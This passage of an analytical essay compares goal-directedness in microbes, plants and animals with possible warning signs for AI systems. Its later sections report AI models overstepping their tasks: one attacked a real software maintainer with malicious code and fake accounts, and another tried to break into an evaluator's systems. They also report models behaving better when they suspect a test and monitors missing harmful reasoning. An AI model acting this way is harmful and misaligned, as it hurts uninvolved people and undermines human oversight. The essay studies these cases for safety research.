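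They also work with the free energy principle and argue that simple organisms already select actions by their expected free energy. Their examples include how *E. coli* responds to warming, how heat protects yeast against oxidative stress, and how *Physarum* slows when a dry spell is due. In each case, they argue, the organism accepts a disadvantage now to avoid a larger one later.

They also give the example of a plant, the common purslane. Living leaves absorb red light but reflect much of the far-red light, which has slightly longer wavelengths, so a low ratio of red to far-red light indicates that other plants are nearby. In 1990 Novoplansky and colleagues surrounded seedlings with a plastic rim two centimetres high. Part of the rim was green, to imitate the light from neighbouring plants, and the rest was grey. The seedlings grew away from the green part, although the rim was so low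 that it filtered direct sunlight only around sunrise and sunset.

These are good examples of anticipation, but they don't show that the organism evaluates its options, because natural selection can favor one response over others without the organism comparing them. Nobody has even shown that slowing down helps *Physarum*.

Kiverstein and Sims also cite a simulation of chemotaxis by Tschantz and colleagues. The simulated bacteria learned the most useful models of their surroundings when they chose actions by expected free energy, which balances the search for food against the search for information. This is evidence that the strategy would help a bacterium that could carry it out, but not that *E. coli* can. The cell's tumbles are poor evidence of a search for information because their direction is random.

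The two sides largely agree about what microbes do. If allostatic control means preparing in advance, microbes have it, and the remaining dispute is about how to use the word "cognition". If allostatic control means selecting an action because of its predicted result, the dispute is empirical, and the evidence so far favours Corcoran and colleagues.

### How to argue for a marker

Consciousness researchers can study a transition without first agreeing on a definition by looking for a transition marker, a property whose presence is good evidence that the transition is complete. *The Transition to Minimal Consciousness through the Evolution of Associative Learning* (Bronfman, Ginsburg and Jablonka, 2016) proposes a marker for minimal consciousness, which means having any felt experience at all. This marker doesn't show where goals begin, since an organism might have goals without consciousness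 or the reverse, but the argument for it is still instructive.

*Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness* (Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka, 2020) begins with the origin of life. Biologists disagree about what life is, but they largely agree on a list of capacities that together are enough for it, such as metabolism, reproduction and a boundary. A system with unlimited heredity can pass on an endless variety of traits, as DNA allows. Unlimited heredity could not have arisen without systems that had everything on the list. Viruses also have unlimited heredity, but they depend on living hosts.

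For consciousness, Birch and colleagues list eight capacities that they think are jointly enough:

- making information available throughout the brain
- combining features into whole objects
- selective attention
- representing the world and the body
- integrating information over time
- evaluating things as good or bad
- agency, in a body
- telling oneself from everything else

Their marker is unlimited associative learning. Ordinary associative learning wouldn't work as a marker, because people can learn some associations without consciously perceiving the stimuli. The book review *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness* discusses this problem. Unlimited associative learning has five features. The animal can learn about a combination of features, such as a black-and-yellow thing that buzzes, and about stimuli that had no earlier meaning for it. It can build one association on another.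 It can link a stimulus to an outcome that comes after a gap in time, and it can quickly change how it responds when an outcome gains or loses value, as in the devaluation test.

Birch and colleagues argue that learning of this kind needs some form of all eight capacities. An animal can't learn about a wasp as a whole, for example, unless it combines the wasp's colour and buzz and picks them out from the background. To learn what its own actions do, it has to distinguish their effects from events it didn't cause.

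The proposal predicts that the five features tend to evolve and develop together, and that damage to one impairs others. Damage to the hippocampus, a brain structure involved in memory, impairs learning across a time gap in humans, rabbits and rats, so it should also impair the other advanced kinds of learning. If experimenters keep people from consciously seeing a stimulus, those people should be able to learn only simpler things about it.

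On present evidence, Birch and colleagues conjecture that unlimited associative learning exists in most vertebrates, some arthropods (including honey bees and fruit flies), and octopuses, squid and cuttlefish, but not in roundworms such as *C. elegans*. Experimenters have usually tested its features separately, even in rats. Birch and colleagues treat this kind of learning as a marker of consciousness, but an animal without it might still be conscious.

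The weakest step in the argument is the one from learning to the list of eight capacities. Together, the eight may be enough for consciousness when well developed, but Birch and colleagues argue only that the learning requires "some basic form" of each, which might not be enough. Some theorists also reject the list because they think consciousness requires a system to represent its own mental states.

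Birch and colleagues limit the claim to evolved organisms. They accept that people might build an AI system with unlimited associative learning but few of the eight capacities. They reply that such a system would owe its existence to organisms that have those capacities.

A marker for goal-directedness would need a similar argument. The obvious candidate is passing both the devaluation and contingency tests, since it is hard to see how an animal could pass them without some knowledge of the effects of its actions. Anticipation is a poor candidate because natural selection can produce it without that knowledge.

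### The case for a gradual scale

The biologist Michael Levin thinks looking for a threshold is a mistake. In *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, Chis-Ciure and Levin treat cognition as a continuum that might begin below the level of the cell, in networks of molecules. They follow William James in understanding intelligence as reaching the same goal by different means. In their view, attributing cognition to a system is a claim about which methods work for predicting and influencing it, and experiments should decide whether that claim is useful.

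They also doubt that the simpler capacities are separate from the higher ones. They quote the bee researcher Lars Chittka, who sees no clear line between cognitive operations and habituation or conditioning. He points out that the circuits that support simple association can also support rule learning and some logical operations.

Levin's best-known evidence comes from planarians, flatworms that can regrow a missing head. Researchers altered the voltage pattern across the bodies of normal, one-headed worms. The worms still had one head afterward, but when the researchers cut the worms into pieces, the middle pieces grew two heads, and they did so again after later cuts. The tissue had therefore stored something about a future body that differed from the present one.

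Chis-Ciure and Levin call this a counterfactual representation. It is counterfactual in that it concerns a body the worm doesn't yet have. But Corcoran and colleagues' third creature also compares the results of different possible actions, and nothing in this experiment suggests that the tissue compares the results of growing one head with those of growing two. The voltage pattern is more like a thermostat's set point, which can also differ from the current temperature.

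To put very different organisms on one scale, Chis-Ciure and Levin measure search efficiency:

K = log₁₀(cost of a blind search / cost of the organism's search)

Efficiency can be measured by the time, energy or anything else the search uses up. K is 0 if the organism does no better than chance, and each extra unit means that its search is ten times more efficient.

The first example is the amoeba *Dictyostelium* moving 100 micrometres, or ten cell lengths, towards an attractant. A cell wandering at random covers a distance L in about L²/D, where D measures how fast it spreads out. With D at 30 to 40 square micrometres a minute, this takes 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. A real cell following the gradient takes about 100 seconds, so it is 150 to 200 times more efficient, which gives a K of 2.18 to 2.30.

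The measure makes claims about simple organisms testable, but it is less neutral than its proponents suggest. K depends on the distance travelled, L, even though they say it corrects for the difficulty of the task. A random search takes a time proportional to L², while a cell moving steadily up a gradient takes a time proportional to L, so the ratio of the two times grows with distance. If the same amoeba followed a gradient for 1,000 micrometres at the same speed, K would be about 3.2, though the cell would be no more intelligent.

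K also depends on what counts as blind search, as Chis-Ciure and Levin stress. They calculate a K of about 21 for planarians, which lose their heads when exposed to the toxin barium and regrow heads that tolerate it. The blind search tries every set of ten genes from the roughly 2,700 whose activity changes. If the worm needed to change only five genes, the same calculation would give a K of about 9. Ten may well be a cautious guess, but it accounts for most of the result.

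The rising bubble is a problem for K too. The bubble gets a high K if drifting at random counts as an option, but a K of 0 if rising is its only possible move.

Even a perfect version of K wouldn't rule out thresholds. Temperature is also a continuous scale, yet water freezes abruptly at one point. Showing that there is no abrupt change between a bacterium and a rat would require comparing how they work, not only how well they perform.

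### Do the capacities arrive together?

If there were a single threshold, the capacities should tend to appear together. The table shows the evidence for each one. "Disputed" means that researchers disagree or that the experiments lack important controls. A dash means the experiments described so far didn't test for the capacity.

| Organism | Cue-based anticipation | Internal clock | Habituation | Association | Action-conditional prediction |
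|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* | Yes | Disputed | – | Disputed | Disputed, probably no |
| Yeast | Yes | – | – | – | Disputed, probably no |
| *S. elongatus* | Likely (short days before cold) | Yes | – | – | No evidence |
| *Physarum* | – | Disputed | Likely | Disputed | Disputed, probably no |
| *Stentor* | – | – | Yes | Disputed | No evidence |
| *Paramecium* | – | – | – | Disputed | No evidence |
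| Box jellyfish | Likely (learned) | – | – | Yes | Open |
| Insects | Yes (learned) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Open |
| Rats | Yes (learned) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Several of the disputed entries rest on thin evidence. Corcoran and colleagues cite a report of daily rhythms in *E. coli*, but no one has established a clock there as firmly as in *S. elongatus*. The dispute about *Physarum* is whether it keeps time in a useful way at all. Chis-Ciure and Levin mention a 2021 review in which Loy and colleagues found that experiments on association in *E. coli*, *Paramecium* and *Physarum* had clear limits and that some had failed to replicate. The disputed entries for action-conditional prediction reflect Kiverstein and Sims's argument that these organisms select actions by their expected results.

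The capacities seem to arise separately. *S. elongatus* has an excellent clock, but nobody has shown that it can learn an association. *Stentor* habituates, but the evidence that it associates is still weak. *E. coli* prepares for maltose using a link that no individual cell had to learn. These combinations don't form a ladder in which each organism has all the capacities of the one below it plus one more. The dashes don't rule a capacity out, since it may be present but untested.

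Timekeeping, habituation and associative learning can rely on separate mechanisms, so selection can produce one without another. The Kai proteins keep time without storing an association, and a simple gene circuit could habituate without keeping time. The capacities in the table therefore don't fall on a single scale, and anyone who wants a practical threshold must first choose which capacity to measure.

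Action-conditional prediction is the capacity most closely tied to goal-directedness in the strict sense, and the table has a clear "yes" only for rats. Corcoran and colleagues would add primates and birds of the crow family. This pattern could reflect a real threshold somewhere among animals with brains, or just which animals psychologists have tested. Contingency tests on insects and jellyfish would help distinguish these explanations. If a jellyfish passed, the capacity would be much older and simpler than the table suggests.

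## Whether such thresholds could warn about AI systems

A practical threshold can still serve as a warning, as high blood pressure does. Doctors can measure it, it usually comes years before a stroke, and treating it lowers the risk. A warning sign for AI would also have to be measurable and appear early enough for people to act, with few false alarms and few missed hazards.

False alarms are a particular problem if most AI models are harmless. Suppose that 5 of every 100 new models would cause serious harm without extra precautions. A test catches 4 of these 5, but it also raises the alarm for 10% of the other 95. Only about 30% of its alarms are then real (4 out of 13.5). In general,

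P(hazard | alarm) = s·h / [s·h + f·(1 − h)]

Here h is the share of models that are hazardous, s is the chance that the test flags a hazardous model, and f is the chance that it flags a harmless one.

Whether a 30% chance is worth acting on depends on the response, as it does for a bacterium that prepares for maltose. A 30% chance would easily justify extra monitoring, which is a small burden compared with serious harm, but it might not justify abandoning the model.

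Nobody knows the values of s and f for any proposed sign of dangerous AI. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, estimated something similar for a smaller problem, models that cheat on its evaluations. It built an automated monitor, revised it several times to reduce false alarms, and then ran it on examples of cheating that people had found by hand, to see how many it missed. There is no such collection of AI catastrophes to test a warning sign against.

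### Predicting what comes next

Anticipation is useless as a warning sign for language models, because developers train them to predict the next word in a text. Even the smallest and oldest models predict events in this sense. In the example above, if all 100 models showed the sign, it would flag all 5 hazardous ones and raise 95 false alarms. A flagged model would have a 5% chance of being hazardous, the same as before the test.

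Action-conditional prediction, at least in words, is not much better as a warning sign. Text is full of descriptions of what people did and what happened next, so a model trained on it can often predict what would follow from each of several actions. It is harder to find out whether the model uses such predictions when it acts.

### Planning ahead

A poet who wants a couplet to rhyme has to think of the last word before writing the second line. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues looked for this kind of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They broke down the model's internal activity into "features", patterns that each correspond roughly to one concept. Features for possible rhyme words became active at the line break, before the model began the second line.

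The researchers then suppressed the features for the planned rhyme and activated those for a different word. This changed how the line ended, but only when they did it at the line break. The model had therefore selected a rhyme in advance, and this affected what it wrote.

The intervention is essential because a model can contain information it doesn't use. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui studied three families of language models at more than ten sizes. In all three families, they could read the coming rhyme from the model's activity at the line break, and more clearly in larger models. But when they transplanted activity from one run into another, only Gemma-3-27B turned out to rely on that information. A detector that only read the activity would have reported planning in many models that weren't using the information.

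The result also depends on what counts as planning. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* requires that the same internal representation cause both the planned word and the words that prepare for it. For example, a model that is going to write "accountant" must first write "an" rather than "a". Some models meet this requirement in simple cases like this one. In couplets, they often settle on a rhyme in advance, but even large models seldom plan far ahead. *What's the plan?* uses a simpler test and finds that, in many models, steering internal activity can change the rhyme or the answer to a question.

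Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, also studied an agent that had learned by trial and error to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can easily get one stuck in a corner. The agent was "model-free", meaning its designers had not given it a model of what its moves would do. The researchers found plans in its internal activity and watched them form. When they altered the plans, the agent's moves changed accordingly. The plans appeared at the same stage of training as the agent began to play better with extra time to compute.

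*Predictive representations* (2024) describes an influential theory by Daw and colleagues, in which goal-directed behaviour in animals comes from a model-based system in the brain and habits come from a model-free one. By that standard, the Sokoban agent should have had only habits. Its training method was a poor guide to what it had learned. The result also goes beyond the experiments of Richens and colleagues, whose agents all had explicit world models.

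Planning is still a poor warning sign, because harmless systems also plan. Some agents plan how to push boxes around a screen, and chess programs have searched ahead for decades. A test for hidden plans could also miss dangerous plans. The rhyme experiments test for planning inside the single computation that produces each word, but many current models write pages of reasoning before they act. A model that never planned beyond the next word internally could still write down a plan and follow it.

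### How hard a model works at its task

A more promising candidate is goal-directedness itself. The obvious way to measure it is to see how well a system achieves a goal, but a system can fail because it lacks the ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by asking how much of its ability a model uses:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of its abilities − random score)

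In one of their tasks, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but every measurement has a random error of about 10%. A separate test shows how accurately the model can measure a block when that is its only task. The researchers use this result to simulate how tall its towers would be if it measured just as carefully while building.

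Suppose random pairs of blocks average 15 cm, and a model would reach 17 cm by using its full measuring ability. If its towers average 16.5 cm, its goal-directedness is 1.5/2, or 0.75. A model that could reach only 16 cm, and did, would score 1 despite building shorter towers.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2025. Most didn't make full use of their abilities. All eight took fewer measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then continued without taking any more.

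The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, so the score seems to reflect a fairly stable property of each model. The score also roughly matched the models' persistence in a separate task, where a tower kept falling down and the model could rebuild it or give up. One model performed better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it didn't come close to fully using its abilities.

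Everitt and colleagues argue that an AI must be excessively goal-directed before it will use unethical or unsafe means to reach a long-term goal. Persistence caused trouble in one of UK AISI's cyber evaluations, where a mistake in the set-up had made the task impossible. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own evaluation systems. It did no damage. A model that gave up easily would have stopped much earlier.

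But customers also want a high score on the block tasks, because it means that the model works hard at the task it has been given. Most models that do so are presumably harmless. The score could also miss the most worrying case, a model with a different goal of its own. Everitt and colleagues measured only goals that they had stated in the prompt, and such a model might put less effort into stacking blocks and so look less goal-directed than it is.

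*Instrumental Choices* (2026) addresses the hazard more directly. It presents a benchmark that measures how often an agent breaks a rule because doing so is a useful shortcut, in realistic settings that don't push it to misbehave. The benchmark separates what models can do from what they tend to do. Such tendencies are hard to measure. According to the paper, earlier studies of self-preservation and similar behaviour found low rates under realistic conditions, but these rates changed a great deal when researchers added a few lines to the prompt encouraging the model to act independently.

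### Changing what the outcome is worth

Unlike the devaluation test for rats, none of these measures tests whether a system acts because of the result its action will bring. Nobody seems to have published a full version of that test for a language-model agent, but some experiments come close.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which an open-weight model, GPT-OSS-20B, moved through simple mazes to a goal square. The model did about equally well when the researchers rotated or reflected a maze, or swapped the start and the goal, so its success didn't depend on a particular layout.

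In another maze, a locked door blocked the way, and the model had to fetch a key first. It succeeded every time. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves took it towards the key.

An agent that picked up keys only to open doors would have ignored a useless key. The model's detours to the key look like a habit, perhaps from training text in which keys are nearly always worth picking up. But the model left the key alone in 83% of runs, so its behaviour mostly depended on what the key was for. The test also differs from the one for rats, because the key was useless from the start of the run. A closer equivalent would be to remove the door while the model was on its way to the key.

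*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) describes an experiment in which language models managed simulated share portfolios and their goal, such as making a profit or reducing emissions, changed partway through. At the end, some models no longer stated the goal they were supposed to have. When the change of goal was the only pressure on them, these models nearly always described a mixture of the two goals. A rat that had partly formed a habit might behave in a similarly mixed way, though a model's statement about its goal is weaker evidence than its actions.

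A full devaluation test should be easier to run on an AI system than on a rat. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, point out that researchers can copy a model exactly, so the copies differ only in what the experimenter does to them. Researchers could teach just one of two copies that the outcome had become worthless, and that lesson would explain any consistent difference in the copies' behaviour over many runs.

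Schulz and Scheuber also point out that a language model, unlike a rat, has been trained on descriptions of how people and animals behave, so it may produce the expected result by continuing a familiar story. They examined 43 studies that described machines in psychiatric terms or induced comparable states in them, and none had ruled out this explanation. They recommend inducing states through the consequences of a machine's own actions, with nothing in its input that names the state.

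The difficulty is more serious for research into human minds than for a warning sign about AI. If a model reliably stops pursuing an outcome that has lost its value, its behaviour depends on that value, whatever the mechanism. But if it stops only because it recognizes a textbook experiment, it may not stop in an unfamiliar situation.

### The thresholds developers use

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve AI developers that have published policies for keeping the risks of their most advanced models acceptable. These policies generally set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack. It is less clear whether any of them sets a threshold for goal-directedness itself.

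Google DeepMind has come close to using such thresholds as warnings. In February 2025, it described plans to monitor its models automatically for illicit use of "instrumental reasoning", which means working out the steps that would serve an end (Google DeepMind, 2025). It did not expect this monitoring to be enough in the long term if the ability grew stronger. The September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* aimed to detect when models reached levels of instrumental reasoning that would let them undermine human control. But it called these levels exploratory and "intended for illustration only", and gave no explicit criteria for deciding whether the risk was acceptable.

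Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the newest version listed on its website, replaced those separate levels in April 2026 with one level for "stealth and situational awareness". A model reaches this level if its instrumental reasoning lets it discover and use details of its situation, and get around basic oversight, so well that the company "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". The company must then assess the risk periodically, including from internal use of the model, and add safeguards if the risk is too high.

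So instrumental reasoning still counts, but as a means to stealth and situational awareness. The threshold concerns what a model could do if it tried. The company then considers whether the model would try when deciding if the risk is acceptable. It may accept the risk if it judges the model very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous.

There are good reasons to put capability first. A model that can't get around oversight is not very dangerous whatever its goals are, and a few lines of prompt can change a model's tendencies much more easily than its abilities. Thieves could also change a stolen model's goals by retraining it.

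The company sets "alert thresholds" slightly below the framework's most serious thresholds, such as the ability to do the work of any of Google's AI research teams. These are meant to catch a model that might otherwise reach the serious level before the next assessment. The framework has no alert thresholds for the stealth level, which it classes as a lower tier of risk, but the company does run early-warning evaluations to see how close a model is to that level.

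All of these thresholds are practical cutoffs on a continuous scale. Setting them requires deciding which abilities would make severe harm possible, but not where agency begins.

### An attack on a real project

In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its task during a test by UK AISI. The task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards and given it internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs.

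In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. To test whether this explained the attack, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident without internet access. In long tasks, a model periodically summarizes its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. They let some copies of the model continue the task, and asked others whether attacking would be harmful and outside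 the rules.

After about four additions, the model said more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But in every run the researchers observed, the copies that carried on with the task attacked even after 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Other models did the same to a lesser extent. Six of the seven models the researchers tested often attacked in situations where they said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between what the models said and did depended partly on the question. When the researchers simply asked whether the maintainer was real, they saw a clear gap in only three models.

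The experiment resembles the tests for animals because it changes the result of an action and tests whether behaviour changes too. Mythos 5 could correctly predict the result of its action but still took it. One could compare it to a rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it now dislikes.

The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers never made the flag less valuable. Mythos 5 may have pursued the flag in a fully goal-directed way and given too little weight to the harm. A tester could distinguish this from a habit by telling the model midway through the attack that somebody had already retrieved the flag. A model pursuing the flag as a goal should stop, while one following a routine might continue. Attacks dropped sharply after the explicit instruction, which counts against a completely fixed routine.

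Either explanation would be bad news for the maintainer. A system can do harm because it pursues a goal too single-mindedly, or because it doesn't act on what it knows about the consequences. A threshold for strict goal-directedness might detect the first problem but would probably miss the second.

The replays also show that asking a model what it would do reveals little. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. A test therefore needs to put the model in the middle of such a task.

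Reading the model's reasoning would not have been enough either. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack contained explicit reasoning about real-world harm. Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer wasn't real. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite a separate incident, analysed by Anthropic, in which the company's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour because the model's faulty reasoning seemed to justify it.

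### Models that suspect a test

Good results on a realistic test are weak evidence of how a model will behave in real use if the model suspects it is being tested and behaves better as a result. Monitoring models in real use is not an easy substitute, since UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

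Suspecting a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's use of a model's internal activity to count cases in which awareness of a test seems to have shaped a real choice. Claude Mythos 5.2, a successor to Mythos 5, met this criterion in 43% of Anthropic's automated audits, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this makes the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

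The replays of the July incident suggest that the effect can be large. A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, didn't attack at all, but its reasoning showed more awareness that somebody might be testing its alignment. Järviniemi and colleagues think this awareness may explain part of the improvement. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of these experiments because it was too aware of being in a simulation for them to trust the results.

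A model may behave well because it has noticed that it is being tested, so the main danger in using the test as a warning sign is that it will miss hazardous models. Saying that a model knew nothing was at stake is a weak excuse for bad behaviour. In the July incident, Mythos 5 claimed that its targets were simulated when they were real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend taking bad behaviour seriously even if the model has said that it is in a simulation.

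People in psychology experiments often work out what the experimenter hopes to see, and may change their behaviour as a result. Biologists don't have this problem with *E. coli*, because a bacterium can't recognize an experiment, although laboratory conditions may be unlike the gut.

A model's awareness that it is being tested may be a better warning sign than anything the tests were designed to measure. Google DeepMind's stealth level concerns whether a model can discover relevant details of its situation and use that knowledge to get around oversight. Recognizing an evaluation is an example of the first ability.

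### How far the biology carries over

The most useful lesson from simple organisms is that an organism can have one capacity without another. AI systems show similar gaps. Some models contain information about a coming rhyme but don't rely on it. Others can measure blocks accurately but don't do so when building a tower, and Mythos 5 could identify an attack as harmful while other copies of it attacked. Testers should therefore measure each capacity separately, in the situations they are concerned about.

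Biology also shows the value of changing the environment. Researchers did this with *E. coli* by reversing the usual link between warmth and low oxygen. Removing the door from a maze, or telling a model that its target is real, works in the same way.

The analogy is much weaker as a source of thresholds. Evolution produced internal clocks, habituation and associative learning in different lineages, so one capacity could conceivably be an early sign of another. A language model acquires many capacities from the same text in a single period of training. They may still emerge in some order, as the Sokoban agent's training suggests. Developers could look for that order by testing versions saved during training, but it would give them weeks or months of warning at most.

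AI systems also have no fixed habitat. To judge whether a microbe's response is an adaptation, biologists ask what usually follows the cue where the microbe lives. A language model's nearest equivalent to a habitat is its training, but people then use the same model to write poems, run software and manage money. A test in one of these settings may be little help in predicting how the model behaves in the others.

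AI systems have already crossed most of the biological thresholds. Current systems predict events, pick up new associations from the text in front of them and describe the likely results of different actions. A warning based on any of these abilities would have gone off years ago. Even strict goal-directedness, which rats show, would be an odd warning sign, because companies are deliberately building agents that pursue goals and rats don't threaten human control.

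### The case for and against

People expect an AI agent to pursue the goal it has been given. The best case for a warning sign based on goals therefore concerns a narrower hazard, in which an agent pursues an outcome nobody asked for, adapts its methods when circumstances change, and continues despite evidence that this will harm people. Researchers can test for each of these behaviours by changing the environment or intervening on the model's internal activity. The behaviours could appear while a model is still too weak to do much damage. The July attack, for example, failed but revealed a tendency that would be far more dangerous in a more capable model.

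A sign of this kind would complement capability thresholds, which indicate how much harm a model could do but not how likely it is to try. Google DeepMind's framework already lets the company consider evidence about a model's tendencies when deciding whether to accept the risk, so better tests would be useful immediately.

The best argument against using such thresholds as warnings is that an AI system can cause harm without a stable goal. Bad reasoning in the middle of a long task may be enough, as it may have been for Mythos 5. A harmful tendency may also appear only with certain prompts or in certain kinds of work, so a model could pass many tests and still have it. The models that most need testing are also getting better at recognizing tests.

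The evidence so far weighs against using a single threshold to set off an alarm about an AI system. There is a good case for repeatedly measuring several tendencies alongside capabilities, and for responding to a bad result with more monitoring and tests.

Researchers could find out fairly soon whether goal-directedness predicts harmful behavior in AI models. Järviniemi and colleagues have built 100 simulated scenarios that measure how often a model attacks people unconnected with its task, and have run eight recent models through them. Researchers could give the same models the block-stacking tasks and a proper devaluation test, then check whether the scores predict how often each model attacks. Eight models are too few for a firm answer, and some would probably recognize the tests. But if the scores were unrelated to the attacks, there would be little reason to use them as a warning.
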